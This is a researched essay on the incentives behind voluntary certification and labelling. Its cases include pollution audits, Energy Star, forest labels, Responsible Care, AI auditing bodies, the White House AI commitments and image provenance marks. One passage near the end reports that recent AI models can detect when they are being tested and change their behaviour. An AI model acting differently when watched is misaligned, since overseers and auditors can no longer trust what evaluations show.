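The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories under the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

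The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories they had not chosen. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from hiring more honest firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so factories just above the limit had less to fear. In the year before the experiment, about one factory in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports probably helped reduce pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

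Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that they helped.

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports an experiment that separated choosing an auditor from paying one. Participants acted as auditors of a supplier's social responsibility. They were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially when the evidence looked bad. Payment alone did not make them more lenient. The researchers think the auditors were returning a favour to the supplier that had picked them. If so, AI developers could keep paying for audits as long as someone else chose the auditor. But a real auditor may also worry about losing a client worth millions, which is harder to reproduce in an experiment.

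The Gujarat method would be harder to apply to a voluntary AI label. The law required the factories to be audited, but a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could give up the label. The repeat visits also worked because two teams can measure the same pollutant in the same way. Two skilled teams testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour may honestly disagree, so a different result on the second test would be weaker evidence that the first auditor had cheated.

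### The gasoline-powered alarm clock

Energy Star was backed by the US government, but until 2010 it mostly accepted manufacturers' own test results. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and 20 products. All four companies became Energy Star partners. The programme approved 15 of the products, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

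Energy Star approved a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and listed a refrigerator on its website within 24 hours. Real companies contacted two of the fake firms to buy products because they had seen the firms on Energy Star's list of partners.

Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. The check worked for two of them, where Energy Star had chosen the verifying firm. For another, the investigators avoided the check by self-certifying that the product met an ozone safety standard.

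The investigation tested how products got the label, so it does not show how many real Energy Star refrigerators wasted electricity. Manufacturers also had a reason to test their competitors' products and report violations. In 2008, after competitors complained, the Department of Energy and LG reached an agreement on how to test some of LG's refrigerators.

The programme ended self-certification within a year. From 2011, a product could carry the label only after a laboratory recognised by the Environmental Protection Agency had tested it and a separate certification body had reviewed the results, according to ENERGY STAR's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation*. ENERGY STAR says certification bodies also retest at least 10% of the basic models. A manufacturer's own laboratory can still do the first test if a certification body supervises it.

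Manufacturers still choose and pay their certification body, which is a conflict of interest, but retesting makes it riskier for a certifier to be lenient. Anyone with the right equipment, including a competitor, can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, but outsiders cannot retest an AI developer's safety work in the same way without access to its models and records.

### Froot Loops as a smart choice

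Outsiders could judge the Smart Choices food label even more easily. Large American food companies launched it in August 2009 as a green tick for products that met nutritional standards. Two established organisations, NSF International and the American Society for Nutrition, administered it. *Attorney General Announces Smart Choices Freezes Program, But Concerns Continue* (2009), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, lists Froot Loops, Cocoa Puffs, ice cream and full-fat mayonnaise among the foods with the tick.

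Margaret Hamburg, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said that some of the products were almost 50% sugar and warned that the FDA would act against misleading labels. The Los Angeles Times' *Unwise ‘Smart Choices’* reports that Tufts University asked the programme to remove the university's name from the website and that at least one member of the expert panel quit. Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's attorney general, began investigating how the programme had chosen its criteria and whether food companies had paid to influence them.

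Skidmore (2009) reported in *Industry backs off food labels after FDA criticism* that the organisers suspended the programme on 23 October. Companies could keep the tick on existing products, so three days later Blumenthal wrote to ask them to remove it.

The problem with Smart Choices was the standard more than the checking. A certifier could apply the rules honestly and still approve a sugary cereal. Likewise, an AI auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its own safety policy even if the policy was weak.

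Smart Choices lasted about two months, while TRUSTe kept selling seals for years after Edelman's findings. The FDA's threat explains some of the difference, but it also mattered that anyone could read the sugar content on the box. If an AI safety certificate became meaningless, the public would probably take much longer to notice.

### Two labels for wood

Competition between labels can raise standards as well as lower them. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose label is meant to show that wood came from responsibly managed forests. The American forest industry's trade association created a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). FPAC's *SFI* dates the program's launch to 1994 and its use of outside auditors to 1998.

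*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compares the two labels' written rules for American forests on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016. Both sets of rules became more demanding, but FSC's tightened more, and its new rules were more likely to cost companies money. Some of SFI's new rules may even have benefited companies.

The two labels covered similar subjects with very different requirements. For example, FSC forbade companies from cutting down certain very old trees, while SFI asked them to support programmes for conserving old forests. FSC required the consent of indigenous peoples, while SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights.

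So the industry's label did not weaken FSC's rules, at least on paper, but it gave companies an easier way to look responsible. A shopper who sees only the logos can hardly tell how much each one demands, and an industry-run label for AI could offer developers the same easier alternative to a strict one. Judge-Lord and colleagues also caution that it is unclear whether the rivals were reacting to each other. For instance, both began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, which outside pressure could explain.

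Rules also need auditors to enforce them, and FSC leaves enforcement to competing certifiers that all award the same label. In *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, Isman (2024) collected the published audit results of forests that held FSC certificates at any time from 2015 to 2019. After adjusting for differences between forests, Isman estimates that the most lenient certifier reported about a third as many violations as the strictest.

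The average forest company would pay over $4,000 more, about 40% of the average fee, for a more lenient certifier, one that reported one standard deviation fewer violations. Most companies stayed with their existing certifier because switching was also costly. Certifiers reported about twice as many violations when the body that licenses them came to inspect. These are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody knows how many violations there actually were.

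Isman then used the model to predict what would happen if FSC expelled its most lenient certifier. Participation would fall by almost 6%, because some companies would give up the label instead of moving to a stricter certifier. Total quality, measured by the violations that auditors find and companies must correct, would still rise by 2.5%. Raising the minimum strictness of all certifiers would also help at first, but beyond an increase of about 250%, so many companies would leave that forests as a whole would be worse off than before. An AI label faces the same limit unless a gatekeeper or a law makes it hard to leave.

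Even strict audits of individual companies can miss fraud between them. If nobody compares the amount of certified wood one company sells with the amount the next reports buying, uncertified wood can enter the supply chain. Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025) covers a report by the investigative group Earthsight that put the value of FSC fraud at billions of dollars a year. FSC (2025) replied that it had made substantial progress and called volume tracking "a critical step" towards more reliable supply chains.

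### Licensed verifiers for AI

AI has no well-established certifier to reform. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), there is no independent way to tell AI companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. The companies decide what to test, what counts as passing and what to publish.

One popular remedy is the independent verification organisation, or IVO. The idea grew out of legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's work on "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI developers pay for their services. The nonprofit Fathom has turned a version of it into model legislation. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the system works like this:

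1. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk.
2. It licenses several expert organisations, the IVOs, to check for those outcomes.
3. Each IVO writes its own technical criteria and keeps them up to date.
4. Developers that volunteer and pass receive a seal, and possibly some protection from lawsuits.
5. A model that no longer meets the criteria loses its seal, and an IVO that does not stay independent of the industry loses its licence.

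Connecticut has gone furthest in adopting independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a law from spring 2026 created a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which offered stronger protection from liability, failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, making certification mandatory for them.

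AI Frontiers objects that under these proposals developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO. Developers could look for the most lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did.

Supporters reply that IVOs would risk losing their licences. They also expect competition to improve the checks, because a trusted seal would give developers an advantage. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, a Fathom author compares IVOs to crash testers, who examine the product itself rather than whether its maker kept a promise. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the draft federal bill would require an IVO to tell the US attorney general if a system stopped complying or became an imminent threat.

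The threat of losing a licence is not enough by itself to keep certifiers honest. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but reporting improved only after the experiment changed how auditors got their work and had others repeat their readings. Fathom does not mention repeat tests in the summary of its plan. They would matter more for AI because there are so few leading developers. An IVO with only four large clients could gain by passing one that deserved to fail if the chance of exposure was below 25%. A certifier of household appliances may have hundreds of clients, so losing one would matter much less.

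Competition between IVOs helps only if buyers can tell a strict one from a lenient one. If every IVO awards the same "gold standard" seal, developers have the same reason as forest companies under FSC to choose the most lenient one. Each seal could instead name the IVO that awarded it, and the state could publish how often clients fail each IVO's assessment and how its verdicts compare with repeat tests. Partnership on AI proposes similar oversight for people who assess AI systems, including public registers and published disciplinary decisions.

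The body that licenses certifiers also needs the right incentives. Isman concludes from theoretical work that this body should not be a profit-maximising company. Connecticut meets this condition by giving the job to a state department, though the department will need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

Legal protection makes a lenient IVO more harmful. TRUSTe's seal could mislead people who trusted it, but a certificate that helps a developer in court could also hurt victims who had never heard of it. But the protection also gives developers a reason to stay in the scheme, so a state could tighten the checks further before they started to leave.

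AI Frontiers argues for requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges a model's safety has money at stake, as early fire insurers did. This could work well for moderate accidents, but not for a disaster whose losses exceed the insurer's capital.

The simplest improvement would be for the state to assign IVOs to developers, at random or in rotation, while developers still paid a fixed fee. This is feasible with five IVOs if each has the skills to test any developer's models. Developers might object to sharing their most valuable secrets with an organisation they had not chosen, so the state would also have to set security requirements for IVOs.

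### The auditors due by the end of 2026

The largest American developers have promised to hire auditors before any of these systems is fully working. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

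Little is known about how independent these auditors will be. The companies are to hire them directly, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could therefore choose its auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor should check.

The terms of the auditors' contracts will matter more than the auditors' names. An auditor that the company can dismiss at any time, or that needs the company's permission to publish, has a strong reason to keep quiet about problems. A contract for several years, a duty to report serious problems to the government, and access to unreleased models would be better signs. It would also help to know how much of the auditor's income comes from the company, including fees for other services.

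The promise is still better than companies assessing themselves. Even a lenient auditor may find mistakes that the company would like to fix, such as a test that staff forgot to run. But signed contracts from six companies would not show that any of their models is safe.

### Who vouches for a signed photograph

For C2PA metadata, the certifier decides only whose signatures deserve trust. C2PA's list of trusted signers names certificate authorities, the companies that issue signing certificates. Under a programme C2PA launched in 2025, a manufacturer has to show that its product follows the format and protects its signing keys before one of these authorities will issue it a certificate.

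C2PA is not fully independent of the companies it judges, because its steering committee includes Adobe, Google and OpenAI, which all offer image generators. These companies have some reason to keep the requirements easy, but they also need other companies' signatures to be reliable, since many false ones would make their own worthless.

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera, with certificates from its own online service. Within weeks a photographer found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. He could load a picture from elsewhere, combine it with a new exposure, and get the camera to sign the result as if it had taken the whole picture. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked every certificate it had issued.

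TRUSTe had revoked only two of its seals in ten years. Nikon had much less opportunity to delay revoking its certificates, because anyone with the same camera could repeat the trick and show the result. Revoking them also affected photographers who had never misused the camera, since Nikon could not easily tell which signed pictures were genuine.

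## Members who take the label without doing the work

A firm that carries a safety label can save money by skipping the work behind it, as long as nobody finds out. It does better to comply when

*q* × *D* > *w*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *D* is what the firm would lose if exposed, and *w* is what the work costs. If the certifier never looks, *q* is close to zero. If it looks but never punishes anyone, *D* is small unless customers react to the news themselves.

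### Why weak checks attract the wrong firms

Suppose a label promises thorough safety tests, and a developer caught skipping them would lose $40 million. A careful developer already runs most of the tests, so the rest would cost it only $2 million a year. A careless developer runs none and would spend $20 million. The careful developer complies if the chance of getting caught is above 5%, but the careless one complies only if it is above 50%.

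The label is also worth more to the careless developer. Customers already trust the careful one, so the label brings it only $3 million a year. The careless one gains $10 million by looking like its rival. The table gives each developer's best choice and its yearly gain in millions of dollars:

| Chance of getting caught | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Joins, skips the work: 3 | Joins, skips the work: 10 |
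| 10% | Joins, does the work: 1 | Joins, skips the work: 6 |
| 30% | Joins, does the work: 1 | Stays out: 0 |

Without checks, the developer with the most to hide gains the most from joining. If membership also cost $4 million a year, only that developer would join, an outcome economists call adverse selection.

A chance of being caught above 25% is enough to keep the careless developer from taking the label, because it would then lose more by cheating than it would gain from the label. Moderate checks can therefore protect the label's meaning, but they don't make the careless developer any more careful.

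Suppose large customers acted as gatekeepers and insisted on the label, making it worth $30 million to the careless developer. With a 60% chance of getting caught, that developer would do the work, because it would gain $10 million that way and $6 million by cheating. With a 30% chance, it would join and cheat, for a gain of $18 million. Gatekeepers that require a poorly checked label can therefore attract members who cheat.

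### Responsible Care

For more than a decade, the American chemical industry ran a scheme with almost no checks. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution and the safe transport of chemicals. Every member had to take part.

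The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

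King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government by how dangerous each chemical was, then compared each plant with others in the same branch of the industry, adjusting for size. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

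Members polluted more than comparable non-members, although the correlation was weak (0.08). They also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry and to have better-known names. This fits the idea that firms join for protection. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, because a company that has an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

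In a simple comparison, members' pollution relative to similar plants also improved more slowly than that of non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, firms still improved more slowly while they were members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

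The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also mention that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make their results look worse than they were.

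Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between the firms that join and those that don't. One of their methods relies on companies joining as a whole, not plant by plant. If Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. The characteristics of a company's other plants can therefore help predict membership without directly affecting pollution at the plant under study.

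Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier draft with a smaller sample found increases of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the model. But neither the draft nor the later paper found that the average member became cleaner.

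Companies could plausibly pollute more if they relax once the label protects them from criticism. Economists call this moral hazard. In the formula, the label lowers *q* when outsiders stop looking closely at the firms that carry it.

Responsible Care nevertheless kept its members and grew to 160 by 1996. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) argues that large companies such as Dow and DuPont kept the programme going because a bad reputation for the industry would hurt them most. They were willing to do the work even though other members, and smaller firms outside the programme, benefited without doing it.

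### What expulsion changes

Lenox also summarises research with Jennifer Nash on four trade associations' environmental programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting the worst polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox presents this link as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations.

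The association of American chemical distributors, the firms that store and deliver chemicals, has expelled members for refusing reviews or audits. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, it started its code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline. They later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to Underwriters Laboratories for review. When it began to require on-site audits in 1998, it expelled nine more that refused them.

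All twelve companies lost their membership for refusing to let an auditor in, which is much easier to prove than a safety problem in a warehouse. However, the association kept their names secret, so their customers could not easily react.

The distributors were stricter than the manufacturers because their business partners cared about the result. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on the firms that handled their products. Distributors were tired of facing a different audit from every manufacturer, which one common audit would replace, and a distributor that failed to satisfy manufacturers could lose its supply. Nash concludes that such codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners.

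A trade association has less reason to be strict with its members because their fees fund it. Lenox adds that antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, and that a member can escape any punishment by leaving. AI developers that tried to police each other would face the same limits.

The American nuclear industry avoided part of this problem by involving a regulator. Its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They also note that the industry had few companies and that regulation reduced competition between them. There are also few leading AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

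### Outside certification without cleaner plants

Responsible Care eventually added outside checks. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a supporter of the programme was already responding to the research by pointing to a new management system and third-party verification of security.

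*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the change, which the association announced in 2002 and launched in 2005. Every member had to pass audits at its headquarters and at some of its plants by the end of 2007, then renew its certificate every three years.

Certification had disappointing results in two studies of plants from 1996 to 2010. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, reports no significant average effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. There may have been a small improvement, but a large one would probably have shown up.

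This may be because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but didn't require it to meet any particular pollution level. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors measured chimney emissions.

Certification could also make less difference over time because non-members came to be legally required to do most of the same things. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

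Certifying management systems can be useful. The two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones, although other research found no such link. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, works in a similar way, so its certificates might also be associated with safer models.

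### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, which served as a label similar to Responsible Care. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, to protect model weights (which a thief could use to run the model), and to mark AI-made images and sound. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House set up no system to monitor whether they kept these commitments.

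In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the eight commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a point whenever the documents supported a yes. Two researchers scored every question separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

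Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%).

Companies did best on marking images and sound, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no such content got the points automatically. The eight that did make it averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

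Protection of model weights scored lowest, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws also scored low, at 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is unlikely to explain that result, because a company that offers a reward wants people to know about it.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. The early group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think its members' existing practices probably fitted the commitments better. Size and specialisation may matter more than the signing date. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average.

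The promises were also less relevant to some of the later companies that signed them. Wang and colleagues point out that companies with very different businesses signed the same commitments, so some that rarely developed models still promised to guard model weights. A zero for one of these companies may reflect how poorly the promise fit its business more than a failure to keep it.

The audit counts only evidence that the companies published. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its most valuable files. The 17% score for weight security therefore reflects how little the companies disclosed. They may have done more of the work than the score suggests, but customers had almost no way of knowing.

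The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by a US government agency.

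A year after the first signing, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on technical measures, such as watermarks and tests by people who try to make a model misbehave, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public. These findings broadly match the later scores.

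Neither exercise shows whether the commitments changed anything. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American factories had to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and no law had made AI companies publish comparable figures for earlier years. A company with a high score may have signed commitments it was already meeting.

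### What outsiders can check cheaply

The answers to the separate questions give a rough idea of which promises outsiders can verify. The last column counts the companies for which Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence:

| Promise | How an outsider could check | Companies with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Read the report | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Read the list of members | 16 of 16 |
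| Reward people who report flaws | Look for the offer | 8 of 16, at least in part |
| Share private safety information with government | Ask the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for all the risks in the commitments | Examine the test records | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Inspect the company's security | 1 of 16 |

Part of this pattern comes from the method, since an audit of public evidence will always give low scores to work done in private. Incentives probably contribute too. A report on a model's abilities also helps sell the model, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on that question to market forces.

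Marks on pictures are easy to check if a public detector exists, because a journalist can generate an image and see whether the tool finds the mark. But the journalist cannot find out whether a developer's staff can copy its model weights onto a memory stick.

This difference has a large effect on the penalty a scheme needs, which we can see by rearranging the formula as *D* > *w*/*q*. If a mark costs $1 million a year and outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing its absence, a loss of just over $1.1 million is enough to make a developer keep using it. If good security costs $20 million a year and outsiders have a 2% chance of discovering that it is missing, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. Developers have their own reason to protect weights that were expensive to train, but a thief could also harm people who have no stake in the company.

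Easy checks can also be shallow. Anyone can confirm that a company has published a safety report, but the report may describe weak tests. Some promises are too vague to check. The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for example, and Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as doing so. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and suggest that companies report on their progress within six months.

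The chemical distributors' approach could help with work that has to stay private. An inspector could examine a developer's security in confidence and publish only whether it met the standard. Customers would still see if a developer had no verdict by the deadline, and the scheme could expel the developer for that alone. The inspector would still have to test the security itself, not only the system for managing it.

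Inspection is harder when the promise is about how a model behaves. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. An inspector could confirm that a developer ran every promised test and still not know how the model will act once customers use it.

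## How unmarked AI output weakens the marks of others

A company that never joins a labelling scheme breaks no promise, but it can still make the members' labels less useful. Provenance marks are especially vulnerable because readers can infer less from a missing mark when fewer generators mark their output.

### What a missing mark tells a reader

Suppose a reader sees 1,000 pictures, 400 of them AI-made. Coverage is 50%, so 200 of the AI-made pictures were marked when generated. Some marks disappear when people edit or upload a picture, and detectors miss others, so the reader finds only 160. That leaves 840 pictures without a detected mark, 600 from people and 240 from AI. The chance that a picture among these 840 is AI-made is 240/840, or about 29%.

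The general formula is

P(AI | no mark) = *p*(1 − *cd*) / [*p*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of all content that is AI-made, *c* is coverage (not cost, as in the developer's formula), and *d* is the chance that a mark survives and a detector finds it. The top line is the share of content that is AI-made but shows no mark. The bottom line adds the content that people made. The formula ignores false alarms, in which a detector finds a mark in a picture that never had one.

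The table keeps *p* at 40% and shows the chance that a picture without a detected mark is AI-made:

| Coverage | 80% of marks detected | All marks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 29% | 25% |
| 80% | 19% | 12% |
| 95% | 14% | 3% |
| 100% | 12% | 0% |

The last generators to start marking make more difference than the first. When detectors find 80% of marks, the chance that a picture with no detected mark is AI-made falls by about 2 percentage points as coverage rises from 0% to 10%, and by about 4 as it rises from 90% to 100%. The effect grows because the group of pictures with no detected mark shrinks, so removing each further AI-made picture changes the group's makeup more.

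Lost marks limit what full coverage can achieve. At 95% coverage, 96 of the 400 AI-made pictures show no mark, and 76 of those were marked but the mark was lost or the detector missed it. Raising *d* from 80% to 95% would cut the reader's doubt from 14% to 6%, while getting every remaining generator to mark its pictures would cut it only to 12%.

### How outsiders gain from other companies' marks

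As more companies mark their output, readers have better reason to believe that an unmarked picture is genuine. In the example, their confidence should rise from 60% when nobody marks to 71% at half coverage and 86% at 95% coverage. A developer that leaves its pictures unmarked therefore free-rides on its competitors, because its users' fakes become more credible each time another company starts marking.

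The average also doesn't show who uses the unmarked tools. Suppose 20 of the 400 AI-made pictures are deliberate fakes. At 95% coverage, 20 of the AI-made pictures come from generators that don't mark their output. If every forger uses one of those generators, those 20 pictures are the fakes. The reader finds no mark on 696 pictures: 600 genuine ones, 76 harmless AI pictures that lost their marks, and the 20 fakes. An unmarked picture is now much less likely to be AI-made than a picture was before marking began (14% instead of 40%), but more likely to be a deliberate fake (2.9% instead of 2%).

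This also complicates the developer's decision. The earlier formula for the tipping point assumes that a developer loses less business by labelling as more of its rivals label, but customers who insist on unmarked output can make that loss grow instead. They spread out among the generators that leave pictures unmarked, and the last such generator can attract them all. Its developer may have more to lose by labelling than any of its rivals did, so adoption can stop short of the whole market even after most companies have joined.

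### Why unlabelled items look more believable

Readers seem to draw conclusions from a missing label. In an experiment published in 2020 by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, 5,271 people judged true and false news headlines. Some participants saw warnings on a portion of the false headlines, and a comparison group saw no warnings. The warnings made the headlines that carried them slightly less believable, but they also made headlines without a warning seem more accurate than they did to the comparison group. The researchers called this second result the implied truth effect.

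This response is partly reasonable, since a headline without a warning is slightly more likely to be true if somebody is checking. Readers go wrong when they assume that everything has been checked. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* notes that no platform can fact-check every story by hand, so some false stories will always go without a warning. Telling people this may not be enough, because the effect persists even when experimenters explain the labelling policy, according to a research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

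Unlike a fact-checker's warning, an "AI-made" label doesn't indicate whether the claim a picture illustrates is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested such labels on images in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI-made pictures made the accompanying claims less believable, whether they were true or false. False claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures became more believable when other pictures had labels. A forger could exploit this by using a generator that doesn't mark its output, or an old photograph with a new caption.

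Partial labelling can hurt honest users too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution reduced trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Partial labelling creates such a mixture, so the first users whose AI work is marked may lose more trust than they would if all AI work were marked.

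*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated and half of whom saw it unlabelled. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Because each participant saw only one version, the study cannot show whether an unlabelled text gains credibility from appearing next to a labelled one.

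Pennycook and colleagues also found a possible remedy. In a second experiment, on which headlines people would share, the implied truth effect disappeared when the researchers marked some true headlines as verified. Participants could then see that an unlabeled headline had not been checked.

### How many image generators mark their pictures

The broadest survey of generators dates from early 2025, before any law in Europe or California required marks. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used systems found through Google Search, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They made at least two pictures with each system, using one harmless prompt ("A PhD student") and one that asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read each system's documentation,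 inspected the files' metadata and ran the available detectors.

They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures, so 14 systems (28%) marked consistently. The results varied greatly by type of system:

| Type of system | Examples | Tested | Marked at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own app | ChatGPT, Gemini | 10 | 8 |
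| An app that uses another company's named model | Bing, Canva | 15 | 6 |
| A model or app running on Hugging Face | Stable Diffusion | 10 | 2 |
| An app that does not name its model | Fotor, Starryai | 15 | 3 |

Most of the marks were fragile. Twelve systems used metadata, which many social media platforms strip from uploads, and only five of these used C2PA's signed format. Eight had an invisible watermark. (Google's Gemini had both kinds, which is why the numbers add up to 20.)

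Marks often disappeared when one company built a model and another sold an app that used it. Six of the eight watermarks came from a free software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply with their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in many other apps built on the same models. A few companies supply most of the models, so a mark built into those models would reach many small apps.

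The 38% is the share of systems that marked their output, not the share of AI pictures that were marked. If those 19 systems produced nine tenths of all AI pictures, up to 90% of pictures would have been marked. The 19 included ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, which are far more popular than most of the apps that did not mark their output, so the share of pictures marked was probably well above 38%. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed.

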